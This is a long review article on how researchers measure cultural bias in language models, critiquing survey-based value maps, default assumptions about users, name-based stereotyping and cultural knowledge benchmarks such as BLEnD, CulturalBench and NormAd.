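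The 6.14 looks too large to be right, though the 1.94 is easier to believe. If countries typically differ by about 0.114 on a question, a result of 6.14 would require the models to miss by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Picking one of the four options at random would miss an average near the middle by only about 0.4. An error in coding the answers, such as a reversed scale, seems more likely than models doing so much worse than chance.

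Playing a person from a named country still changes newer models' answers a lot without bringing them much closer to the answers of people there. When Wedgwood and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4, its answers moved by 0.193 on average, but the gap between its answers and those of the country's people shrank by only about a sixth as much. Daryani and colleagues got larger improvements by asking for percentages, so the role play may partly explain the small gains.

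### Leaving out "no preference"

Khan and colleagues also examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues (2025) that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. In that earlier study, the model had to choose between two outcomes, and its choices ranked American lives below Chinese lives and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives.

Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, testing every pair of 11 countries in both orders. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favored some countries over others. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, it chose that for every pair.

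They conclude from this that the test format produced the ranking, which goes a little too far. If a model had no leaning, its forced choices should roughly even out over all the pairs and both orders, and GPT-4o's did not. The ranking may reflect a weak tendency that disappears whenever the model can abstain. Still, reporting the ranking without mentioning that the model could not abstain misrepresents the model. Some survey questions also force a choice. The map's question on trust, for example, offers only two answers, that most people can be trusted or that one needs to be very careful.

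### How much of a map position is noise?

Nguyen and Ahmad measured how far chance and wording move the models on the cultural map. They gave the ten questions to twelve models and computed a noise-to-signal ratio for each model $m$ on each question $q$:

$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

Each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The first, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, is the spread of a model's answers over ten runs of the same prompt. These answers can differ because models generate words partly at random. The second, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$, is the spread over 30 prompts that introduce the question differently. The denominator, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, is the spread between the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means a model's own variation is larger than the typical difference between models.

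For GPT-4o on the question about national goals, the three figures are 0.42, 1.14 and 0.67, so the ratio is about 2.3. Three of the 120 model-question pairs have no ratio because of refusals. Noise exceeded signal in 49 (42%) of the other 117. The question on abortion was the least reliable, and the question on children's qualities was the most reliable.

The 30 prompts came in three tones: neutral, friendly ("We'd love to hear your genuine perspective") and combative ("Answer the following survey question directly and decisively"). Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, twelve times the distance between GPT-4o and Finland, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. Each position is an average over ten wordings, so averaging over wordings doesn't remove the effect of tone. Mistral-7B is one of nine small models, out of twelve in total, that the researchers ran themselves, so the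 largest shift may not carry over to leading models.

The direction of the results was more reliable. Two models refused too many questions to be placed, but the other ten were all on the self-expression side under the neutral tone, with horizontal positions from 0.88 to 6.05. On average, both of the other tones moved the models further toward self-expression and secular-rational values.

The ratio is a flawed test of cultural bias because its "signal" is the spread between models. Suppose every model rated abortion between 9.0 and 9.4 out of 10, while no country averaged above 8. The spread between models might be 0.15 and the noise 0.3, giving a ratio of 2. The question would fail the test even though it had detected a shared bias with very little error. The ratio is suitable for testing whether two models really differ. To test whether models as a group lean toward some countries, researchers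 should compare the noise with the spread between countries, as Khan and colleagues did.

A large denominator can also keep the ratio low when a model's answers are unstable. Across the 30 prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's first answer on homosexuality differed from 25 of its other 29. Its ratio was still only 0.57 because the models disagreed so widely on that question.

Nguyen and Ahmad also argue that if training data explained the Western lean, AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, should have moved toward Arab countries. But AceGPT refused to answer the question on national pride under all 30 prompts and often refused others, so it has no position on the map. As an illustration, they filled in the scale's midpoint for national pride, which put the model nearest to East Asia and Eastern Europe.

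AceGPT's position on the map can't support the argument because it depends on an invented answer, which would itself push the model away from any country whose people are very proud of their nationality. AceGPT also gave a usable answer about God's importance under only four of the 30 prompts, and its ratio of 5.56 on abortion was the worst in the study. All the questions were in English. Nobody knows where AceGPT belongs on the map, and its refusals aren't evidence for or against any claim about its training data.

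### Forced choices and free answers

Most survey studies make the model pick an option, which few users ever do. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects the results of an online political quiz with 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave language models this quiz used prompts meant to force a choice. Röttger and colleagues also tested forcing prompts, some of which said the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose. When they left out the forcing instruction, three of the four GPT models they tested never gave a usable answer.

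Small changes in wording moved GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's 2020 positions on the quiz's chart. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings.

The researchers then had the two models write freely, for example in a blog post, while still taking a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 23. Neither switched the other way on any statement. Random noise would have produced changes in both directions, so the multiple-choice format seems to have made the models more likely to agree. Repeating the quiz would not remove this error.

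In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) applied the same idea to culture. They had five models answer the ten map questions as a person from Bangladesh, Germany or the United States, in four formats. GPT-4o matched the free answers to survey options, and its matches agreed with the researchers' own about 96% of the time. The table averages their results for English prompts across the models and countries. The second column gives partial credit for near misses.

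| Format | Exact matches with the survey | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 43% | 67% |
| Options in reverse order | 35% | 66% |
| Free answer, must take a stance | 37% | 69% |
| Free answer, no constraint | 40% | 70% |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models align better with cultures when they can answer freely. These averages give that little support: free answers gain about three points with partial credit and lose a few on exact matches. The researchers relied mainly on counting which format scored highest in each case, and two of the four formats were free ones, so free answers would win half of the time by luck. (The preprint's figures for Bengali prompts largely repeat the English ones, shifted by a column, which looks like a copying error.)

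Their evidence of instability is much stronger. Reversing the options cut GPT-4o's exact matches with Bangladesh from eight questions out of ten to four. *GYROval* (2026) summarizes the wider dispute over forced-choice questions. Some researchers find that answers become nearly random after correcting for the order and labels of the options, others find that alignment improves without fixed options, and one group finds that models answer fairly consistently in both formats.

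### Matching the averages without matching the people

The results also depend on how a model generates its answer. It can take the likeliest word at each step (greedy decoding) or draw words at random according to their probabilities (sampling). *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared the two methods on 143 World Values Survey questions with four small models. When Mistral reasoned before answering and used sampling, the mean squared difference between its answers and American averages was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. With greedy decoding, the difference was 0.188, more than twice the 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the farthest apart of the countries compared.

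Libovický also checked whether a model's answers to different questions correlate as people's do. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He compared the correlations among survey respondents with those among repeated runs of a model. The patterns differed between countries by 0.64 to 0.95 on his measure. Mistral's pattern differed from the American one by 1.62, even though its average answers in the same setup had closely matched the American averages.

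Mistral's average survey scores resembled those of a Western population, but its responses lacked the structure that makes such averages informative about a population. This is a problem for validity, even if perhaps nobody should expect repeated runs of one model to vary as separate people do.

### Direction and position

These criticisms do not change the conclusion about the direction of the bias. The map alone could not establish that direction, because the order of the answer options may have affected the results. But Atari and colleagues found a similar bias over a far larger set of survey questions, and Arif and colleagues found one in free-text advice, which has no options to reorder. These methods are unlikely to share an error.

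The surveys do not reliably establish a model's exact position. Claims that GPT-4o is closest to Finland, or that one model is slightly more Western than another, need a margin of error, which few studies report. Changes in tone alone can shift a model's position by up to 2.4 units, which could change many such rankings.

A sound survey test would include at least the following:

- A plan, published in advance, that fixes the questions, prompts and scoring. Khan and colleagues recommend this so that researchers can't pick the version with the neatest result.
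- The survey's original wording. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" to get around AceGPT's refusals, and the median noise ratio for that question fell from 1.45 to 0.95 when they restored the original.
- Reversed or shuffled options and more than one tone, with the range of results reported next to the average.
- Dozens of sampled answers per question and more than one measure of distance, as Libovický advises.
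- Separate counts of refusals and neutral answers, since dropping them makes a model look more opinionated than it is.
- A comparison of the noise with the differences between countries. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest leaving out questions with a ratio above 1, but that could discard the very questions on which all models share a bias.
- A check against what the model does outside the survey. Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that resemble real use, and *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* presents a method that looks for values in a model's open-ended writing.

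## What do models assume when the user names no culture?

People usually ask a chatbot for a dinner idea, a bedtime story, a city to visit or help with a family quarrel, and they often don't mention where they live. A model's default output is therefore better evidence of what users see than its answers to survey questions.

Default outputs are also harder to score than survey answers. A model's survey answers can be compared with those of people who were asked the same questions, but nobody has polled Nigerians on what to tell a woman whose husband wants her to quit her job. Researchers instead have another model rate the text, measure the probabilities that the tested model gives to particular words, or make the tested model choose from a list.

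### Ten dilemmas, 840 answers

The marriage dilemma is one of ten in Jeripity Venkata's audit of Claude, GPT and Gemini. In others, a husband wants his wife to give up her career, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while the parents grow frail, and an employee is certain the manager is wrong.

The prompts came in four versions: English with no country, a country's own language with no country, that language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and English with the same sentence. The first version served only as an American baseline, and the other three were used for each of nine other countries. That makes 28 sets of 30 answers, or 840, and the user stated a country in 540 of them. The abstract refers to seven languages, but the tables list nine.

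Two more models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. No human rated the answers. The two models' ratings correlated at 0.575, so one model's ratings account for only a third of the variation in the other's.

The judges also knew the user's country, and might have rated the same advice differently for a Nigerian and an American. This can be checked for Nigeria because the study used English as the local language there, which made the Nigerian prompts that named no country identical to the American baseline. The two sets of answers scored 4.17 and 4.23, so knowing the country seems to have made little difference to the judges, at least in that case.

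The audit's average gap of 0.76 points between the advice and local values rises to 1.85 for Nigeria. To get these gaps, Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma with a World Values Survey question, rescaled the country's average answer to run from 1 to 5, and subtracted it from the advice score. But the questionnaire of the World Values Survey shows that four of the five questions are about something else:

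| Question | Topic according to the audit | What the survey asks | Dilemmas affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | 3 |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | 1 |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | 2 |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | 2 |
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is | 2 |

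So the figure for women's careers in India actually records how much Indians trust universities.

The audit's rescaled score for Japan is also higher than its stated formula gives. According to *World Values Survey* (2023), a page in the International Household Survey Network's data catalog, 80.6% of Japanese respondents thought that greater respect for authority would be a bad thing, 16.7% didn't mind and 1.8% thought it would be good. Under the formula, those answers come to about 4.6, but the audit uses 5.00. Perhaps it set the ends of the scale at the most extreme countries' scores instead of the question's most extreme answers, which would also explain why many of its figures are exactly 1.00 or 5.00.

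Even with correct questions, a difference of zero between an advice score and a country score would have no particular meaning, because a 5 for advice is a judge's impression of a text and a 5 for a country is a position among survey averages. The American results illustrate this. The table below gives the average advice scores and the gaps, some of which are calculated from the audit's published figures rather than stated in its text.

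| Country | Own language, no country named | English, country named | Gap from survey figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.78 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 3.85 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.02 | +0.9 |
| India | 3.15 | 3.05 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.40 | +0.7 |
| United States | 4.23 | (not tested) | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.77 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.50 | +0.2 |
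| Japan | 3.90 | 3.50 | −0.4 |

Even Americans supposedly receive advice that is 0.6 points too individualist for them, compared with an average gap of 0.76. Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India, although the audit names Nigeria and India as having the largest. Japan's negative gap depends on survey figures of 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, and the advice to Japanese users was no more collectivist than the advice to users from China or Mexico. The audit nevertheless interprets that gap as a sign that models represent Japan as more group-minded than it now is.

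Comparing the models' advice across prompts avoids relying on the survey, and those results look sounder. Advice in response to English prompts averaged 4.23 when no country was named. Adding the user's country lowered the average to 3.71, with country scores ranging from 3.05 for India to 4.40 for Germany. The models therefore seem to assume the user is individualist and adjust when the prompt names a country. Changing only the language generally had less effect. Hindi had a strong effect, but the other seven non-English languages averaged 4.0, and Nigerians writing in English without naming their country got the same advice as Americans.

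Advice in English stayed above the midpoint for all nine countries even when the model was told the user's country, so missing information about the user's location can't explain the whole lean. A pure test of defaults, which names no country, could not have shown this.

The midpoint may not be the right target. In one dilemma, a person has had severe anxiety for almost a year, a doctor has recommended a therapist, and the family objects out of shame. Most advisers in Lagos or Boston would side with the person, and the judges would presumably rate that advice as individualist. Scores also vary considerably by topic. Adding the survey figures back to the reported gaps gives advice scores of about 4.3 for the wife's career and 4.2 for the arranged marriage, but only 3.1 for challenging a manager. On this evidence, the models advise users as if they are free to defy relatives but should be careful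 with their manager.

### Swapping one word in a sentence

The user's language is a clue to their culture, but older models often failed to use it. In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT models questions in languages other than English, on topics such as holidays and songs. The models often answered with examples from English-speaking culture, and GPT-4 did so the most. Prompts that drew attention to culture reduced this tendency considerably.

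A list of holidays shows which items came out on top, but not by how much. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, developed a finer test by entity substitution, which means swapping culturally specific words in an otherwise unchanged sentence. Their title refers to models that, given an Arabic sentence about going for a drink after prayer, suggested alcohol. The test, called CAMeL, works as follows:

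1. The researchers collected 20,368 names, dishes, drinks, cities and other items in Arabic, and labeled each as Arab or Western.
2. They took real posts from Twitter and blanked out the item. In 250 sentences only an Arab item fits, as in one where a cook praises their own Arab cooking and adds "today I made ___". Another 378 are neutral.
3. They put Arab and Western items into the same blank and recorded the probability that the model gave to each.
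4. They compared every Western item with every Arab item and counted how often the Western one was more probable.

For a sentence $t$, with Arab items $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and Western items $b_1,\dots,b_M$, the Cultural Bias Score is

$$\mathrm{CBS}(t) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\left[P(b_j \mid t) > P(a_i \mid t)\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the Western item is more probable and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives kabsa a probability of 4% and mansaf 1%, and gives lasagna 2% and hamburger 0.5%. Of the four pairs, the Western dish wins only one (lasagna over mansaf), so the score is 25%.

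A model that handled the Arab sentences correctly would score close to 0. The models that Naous and colleagues could score got between about 40% and 65%, roughly the same as on the neutral sentences. Models trained only on Arabic text did somewhat better than most multilingual ones, but still badly. Putting a few Arab examples before the sentence lowered most scores, but adding only the label "Arab" hardly helped.

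Naous and colleagues describe this as a preference for Western items. That is a little strong for a model at 45%, since choosing at random would score 50%. The averages do establish that the models barely used the context. Clearer signs of a Western default come from neutral sentences about particular kinds of item, where some scores reached 70% to 80%.

The same swaps also affected practical tasks. In Arabic text, most models recognized Western place names more accurately than Arab ones, by up to 20 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly all models were more likely to misclassify a sentence as negative when it contained an Arab item.

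*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025), one of two successors to CAMeL, extended the test to nine Asian languages and four open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. In most cases, the models gave the Western item a higher probability in 30% to 40% of pairs, even in sentences where only the Asian item made sense. The share was only slightly higher in neutral sentences. Qwen, a Chinese model, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

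These scores are below 50%, so the models usually favored the local item, but context still had surprisingly little effect. Part of the remaining error may come from how Camellia calculates a name's probability. Models process long words in pieces, and Camellia multiplies the probabilities of the pieces, which puts names split into many pieces at a disadvantage.

The other successor, CAMeL-2, runs matching tests in Arabic and English. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found smaller performance gaps between Arab and Western items in English than in Arabic. Camellia had a similar result when models picked an item out of a paragraph. Accuracy on Asian and Western items mostly differed by 1 to 5 points in English and often by 12 to 20 in the Asian languages, though there models usually did better on the Asian items. Writing in one's own language therefore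 doesn't guarantee more even treatment.

The method requires the model's probabilities for words that the researcher chooses. OpenAI did not supply these for GPT-4, so Naous and colleagues could not score it. When a developer withholds these probabilities, researchers have to judge the model by what it writes or picks.

### Can a word about location undo the default?

A default would matter less if mentioning a country reliably replaced it. Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCo*, measured the default and the adjustment separately. Their test has 304 everyday questions on food, family and leisure, written without reference to a country. Each offers four answers, and each answer is ordinary in a different one of 12 cultures, so none is wrong. Six models answered at four levels of context:

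- no information about the user
- the user's location
- the location, plus an instruction that the user wants a familiar, "locally appropriate" choice
- a one-line cultural fact about each of the four answers, with no location

The researchers rotated the order of the answers. For each culture, they then divided the number of times the models chose its answer by the number of times that answer was an option, and scaled the results to add up to 100%. A model with no preference would score 8.3% for each culture.

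When given no information about the user's culture, the models chose British answers 18.2% of the time and American answers 17.0% on average. Together, these two of the twelve cultures accounted for about 35% of choices, while Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian answers accounted for 3.0% each. All six models showed this pattern. Choices were most concentrated in DeepSeek V3.2 and least concentrated in the small Gemma 3n E4B.

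Some of this may be reasonable inference. Every question was in English, and someone who writes in English is more likely to live in Britain or the United States than in Ethiopia. An answer common in Britain can also be common in many other places. For example, a model that picks football over a regional game has chosen the more widespread sport, which may or may not reflect a preference for British culture. Neither point explains the answers the models gave when they were given the location.

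When given a location, the models picked the matching answer 43% to 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding a direct request for a local choice raised this to between 50% and 66%. GPT-5.4 Nano, the least responsive model, still failed to pick the local answer half the time. The failure rate was highest for Northern Nigeria (59%), Ethiopia (52%) and Assam, a state in northeastern India (45%). The models also chose these three cultures' answers least often when the user named no culture.

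Arora and colleagues go further and conclude that such prompts widen the gap between well-represented and poorly represented cultures. Their gap measure rose in all six models, from about 0.11 to 0.17 on average. But they define the measure as a difference in shares of choices, and a rough calculation from their success rates puts the largest possible difference at about 0.12. The 0.17 looks like a difference in success rates, which are much larger than the shares.

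Stating the user's location helped every group, but it helped those from Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam least. The relative gap between these three cultures and the other nine still narrowed. By default, the models chose the nine cultures' answers 2.8 times as often as those of the three. With the location and the instruction, they matched the user's culture about 64% of the time for the nine and 48% for the three, a ratio of 1.3.

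The cultural facts barely changed the models' choices. This is weak evidence for the deeply entrenched preference that Arora and colleagues infer, because one dish being popular in Ethiopia and another in Spain is no reason to choose differently for a user who could be from anywhere.

### What gets left out, and what gets a label

A default answer can be good on its own and still be part of a harmful pattern. Paris, for example, is a reasonable suggestion for an art lover who asks which city to visit. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) collected 280 answers to such questions, covering seven interests such as art, museums and spirituality. Southern European cities appeared in 49% of the answers, and Western European and East Asian cities in 41% each. Eight of the world's 22 regions never appeared: Western, Central and Eastern Africa,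 Central Asia, the Caribbean, Melanesia, Micronesia and Polynesia.

Qadri and colleagues call this erasure by omission. It also happens within regions, since London was the only place in Northern Europe that the answers mentioned. Tourism figures would produce a somewhat similar ranking, so the answers may reflect where people already go, but repeating that ranking to every user does nothing for the places at the bottom.

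Their other category is erasure by simplification, in which a place appears but only in one role. The researchers had a model describe 50 cities, and paid workers labeled the themes in 2,500 descriptions. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture (art, museums, architecture) most were Western, and nine of the ten whose descriptions mentioned it least were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten whose descriptions mentioned the economy most were also in Africa or Asia. In the travel answers, South Asia was prominent only for spirituality.

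Wording can also mark some cultures as exceptions. *Culture-Gen* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had three models write about food, clothing and other topics for 110 countries and regions. The models tended to attach the word "traditional", or an explanation in parentheses, to things from non-Western cultures. For example, a model might describe a neighbor in one country as wearing a shirt and a neighbor in another as wearing a traditional garment. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the second implies that the clothes are unusual and that the reader comes from somewhere else.

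Models may produce little that is specific to some cultures. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) examined the foods and clothes that OLMo-7B, an older open model, produced for 110 cultures. For some cultures that its training text seldom mentioned, the model produced no items that it had memorized as belonging to them. It also tended to produce extremely common items whatever culture the prompt named. The most common items are not always Western, and models favor Japan when they answer open questions about culture.

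### Guessing from a name

A model could avoid a Western default by inferring the user's culture from clues in the conversation. A name is the most obvious clue, but experiments show that names can lead models to stereotype. In their work on CAMeL, Naous and colleagues asked models in Arabic for a story about a character, giving only the character's name. When the name was Arab, the models used "poor" more often and emphasized tradition, and many of the stories began with the character's birth into a poor and modest family. The models used "wealthy" more often for men with Western names.

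Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) studied the same inference about users in *Presumed Cultural Identity*. A chatbot may get a user's name from the user's message, a résumé or a stored record of an earlier conversation. The researchers combined names from many cultures with everyday requests for suggestions, and found that the answers reflected strong assumptions about the user's culture. A name is poor evidence of culture because it may come from a grandparent, a spouse or a fashion, and a person named Nguyen in Texas who asks for a dinner idea may want barbecue.

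Stating a nationality can also make a model's advice worse. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, adding "I am from India" to the English prompts lowered the average score from 4.23 to 3.05. The audit counts this shift as progress because it brings the advice closer to the survey figure. But one of the people asking is a wife who says she does not want to give up her career. If mentioning India makes the model give more weight to her in-laws' wishes, the model has based its answer on the supposed values of other Indians instead of her own.

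### Asking, guessing or defaulting

A model that doesn't know the user's culture can ask, guess or fall back on a default. A default serves the majority but fails the same minority every time. Guessing saves the user from answering a question but risks stereotyping them. Asking avoids both errors, but it slows every conversation, and some people would rather not explain their background for a request as simple as a recipe.

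The choice should depend on what is at stake. Let $p$ be the probability that the default suits the user, $L$ the harm if it doesn't, and $c$ the cost of a question. Asking is then better than defaulting when

$$(1-p)\,L > c.$$

For a dinner idea, $L$ is tiny, so the model can just suggest something. For a question about inheritance, where the wrong country's rules could cost the user money, it should ask. But $p$ varies between people. If the default suits nine users in ten, a developer who looks only at the average will conclude that the model should rarely ask. The tenth user then gets nearly all of the errors, and may start to write differently, since biased suggestions can influence people's own prose.

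It is also unclear what the default should be when a model doesn't ask. Naous and colleagues point out that Arabic speakers living outside the Arab world might want a model to follow the customs where they live, so even a default matched to the language would be wrong for some of them.

When the stakes are low, a model can often state its assumption, or offer suggestions from several places, and let the user correct it. None of the three main tests here would reward that. CAMeL measures only probabilities, and the judges in the advice audit had no score for a useful question. DiSCo accepts only one of four letters, so asking where the user lives would not count as a valid answer.

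## How well do models know and portray other cultures?

Models tend to give British or American answers when a prompt doesn't name a place, but they may answer questions about other cultures more accurately than those defaults suggest. To test this, researchers ask about a named culture and compare the model's answer with one from local people or a reference work.

### Who decides what is correct?

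Anyone who builds a cultural benchmark has to decide who writes the questions, who checks them and which answers earn a point.

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 500 questions about food, sports, family, education, holidays and work, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" People from 16 countries and regions wrote the questions, and the researchers dropped those that made sense in only one country. Five people in each place then answered every question in a few words, and a model's answer is correct if it matches any of theirs. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is the most common local answer, and the wrong options are answers from other countries.

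In BLEnD, only about three of the five annotators, on average, gave the most common answer to a question. A model scores a point if its answer matches one from any local annotator, so an ordinary snack that none of the five mentioned counts as wrong.

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) requires more agreement on its answers. The researchers asked people to describe customs they knew from experience. An AI helper turned each description into a four-option question, which that person could then revise to make it harder for a model. One question is "What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats?", and the answer is a packet of tissues. Five people from the region checked each question, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed on an answer. That rule cut more than 3,000 questions to 1,696, covering 45 countries and regions.

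*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests models on etiquette norms for 75 countries, taken from the Cultural Atlas, the reference site that CultureLens also uses. GPT-4 Turbo turned these norms into some 2,600 short stories with no place names. In one story, Michael clears his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model being tested has to say whether this was acceptable. For Egypt the correct answer is no, because the norm there is to leave a little food. The Atlas draws on interviews with community members, but the workers who checked a sample of the stories came from the United States, Mexico and India. A NormAd score therefore measures agreement with the Atlas, and only indirectly measures agreement with people from the countries it describes.

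### A choice of four or a blank line

Myung and colleagues tested 16 models in 2024. On short-answer questions, the models averaged 79% for the United States and 12% for Ethiopia, where the questions were in Amharic. Reviewers found that nearly half of the wrong GPT-4 answers they examined about Ethiopia were stereotypes. GPT-4 also often answered questions about food in West Java with seblak, a famous local dish, regardless of what was asked.

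The gap has since narrowed, but how much depends on the format. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD to 33 pairs of languages and places and invited other teams to compete on it. The table gives scores for GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that served as a baseline.

| | Short answer, local language | Short answer, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
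| France | 78.6% | 67.4% | 97.4% |
| Japan | 66.4% | 54.0% | 89.0% |
| Egypt | 64.6% | 58.2% | 94.3% |
| Basque Country | 46.0% | 53.6% | 93.2% |
| Ireland | 41.0% | 60.0% | 91.1% |
| Morocco | 31.2% | 43.4% | 84.9% |

The model scores 47 points higher on France than on Morocco when it has to write an answer in the local language, and 12 or 13 points higher when it picks from a list. The top-ranked team in the short-answer contest gave a newer model, GPT-5.2, passages retrieved from a collection of cultural documents. This system averaged 59.5% on the new data, the same as GPT-4.1 alone.

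Some of the short-answer gap comes from the scoring. A program checks whether the model's words match the annotators' words, which is harder to do fairly in languages whose words change form a lot. When people regraded one team's Persian answers, the score rose by 18 points. Training data inflates some scores. Several systems scored 100% on older BLEnD questions about China, and Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers had trained GPT-5 and Gemini on the published questions, so the paper's main results cover only the new datasets.

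Models can often guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. Chiu and colleagues tried a crude method that ignored the question and picked the option most closely associated with the country's name. It got 40% right, compared with 25% expected by chance. So they made a harder version in which the model judges each of the four options true or false and earns a point only if all four judgments are correct. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, scored 89.6% on the original version and about 61% on the harder one, while people scored 92.4%.

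Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that judges each option correctly 89% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right only 63% of the time. Questions with several right answers are better evidence of a real weakness. When asked which utensils Chinese people usually use, a model tends to choose chopsticks and reject the spoon. Knowing only the most typical fact about a country is close to knowing only the stereotype. On questions with several right answers, o1 scored 45.5 points lower than on questions with a single answer, while people scored 6.1 points lower.

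The gap is even wider in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), which tests models on the culture of one of Nigeria's largest peoples. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, chose the right option 89.9% of the time. When it had to write its own answers to 59 of the questions, human evaluators judged only two (3.4%) fully correct. "Fully correct" is a strict standard, and the 59 questions may not be typical, but neither is likely to explain most of the 86-point difference.

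### Newer models on harder questions

Easy questions no longer separate good models from mediocre ones. In *CultureForest* (2026), a test of reasoning about cultural norms, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much older open model Llama 3.3 70B all scored above 91% on the easy items. The three newer models scored between 50% and 58% on the medium and hard items.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, had native speakers write 1,064 factual questions in 11 languages from local sources, with no options to choose from. Their results for 21 models include these:

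| | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 is the worst of the four models by the usual measure, but it gave half as many wrong answers as GPT-5.5. Someone who wants to know how to behave at a funeral in Thailand is better off with no answer than with a confident wrong one.

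These percentages do not show what share of a culture a model knows. The test is hard partly because Chen and colleagues tried the questions on three models beforehand, flagged those that a model kept getting right, and revised or replaced some of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded all the answers, including its own, though it only had to check them against a reference answer.

NormAd understates what the newest models know. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These two scored 90% and 93% when the prompt stated the relevant rule of etiquette, but 56% and 65% when it gave only a country.

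Most of that drop comes from a flaw in the test. For about 30% of the stories, the correct answer is "neither" because Rao and colleagues deliberately paired them with an unrelated rule. For example, a story about a guest who greets her host and thanks her before leaving is paired with a rule about dressing neatly. "Neither" is a sensible answer when the model is given that rule. But when the model is given only the word "Peru", the prompt doesn't mention a rule about clothes, so "yes, that's acceptable" is a good answer that NormAd marks as wrong.

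Gemini got none of these stories right when given only the country. On the rest, the published figures imply accuracy of 94% for Gemini and 80% for GPT-5.6. Those scores are respectable, but GPT-5.6 missed 38% of the violations, while recognizing 97% of the acceptable actions. It would therefore sometimes tell a traveler that an offensive action was acceptable.

### How much of a standard test is Western?

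Cultural knowledge also affects scores on tests not designed to measure it. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in English covering 57 subjects, has long been a standard measure of general ability, and developers use translations of it to test models in other languages. For *Global-MMLU* (2025), a team led by Shivalika Singh had annotators label 2,850 MMLU questions, 28% of which they judged to require culturally specific knowledge. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe.

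Translating MMLU into Telugu does not change what its questions are about. A question about American constitutional law still tests knowledge of the United States, so a good score on Telugu MMLU partly reflects that knowledge.

The order of the models also changed when the team scored the culturally sensitive questions separately. Suppose 30% of a test's questions are cultural. Model A answers 80% of the neutral questions and 70% of the cultural ones correctly, while model B gets 78% of both. B scores higher overall, 78% to 77%, although A is better on the neutral questions. Chen and colleagues also found that model rankings differed between an English factual quiz, a Chinese one and their own. A single multilingual ranking is therefore a poor guide for choosing a model to use in one country.

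### Is the problem the culture or the language?

GPT-4.1 scored 60% on Irish life in English and 41% in Irish. The model must have known some things that it couldn't express in Irish, or that the scoring program couldn't recognize in Irish. A low score in a local language can come from ignorance of the culture, weakness in the language, or both.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two across 79 models and 13 languages. Every model answered general and local questions in both English and the local language. The general questions were the 2,058 Global-MMLU questions that annotators had labeled as free of cultural content. The local questions came from regional exams and benchmarks, and covered matters such as a country's history, laws and festivals.

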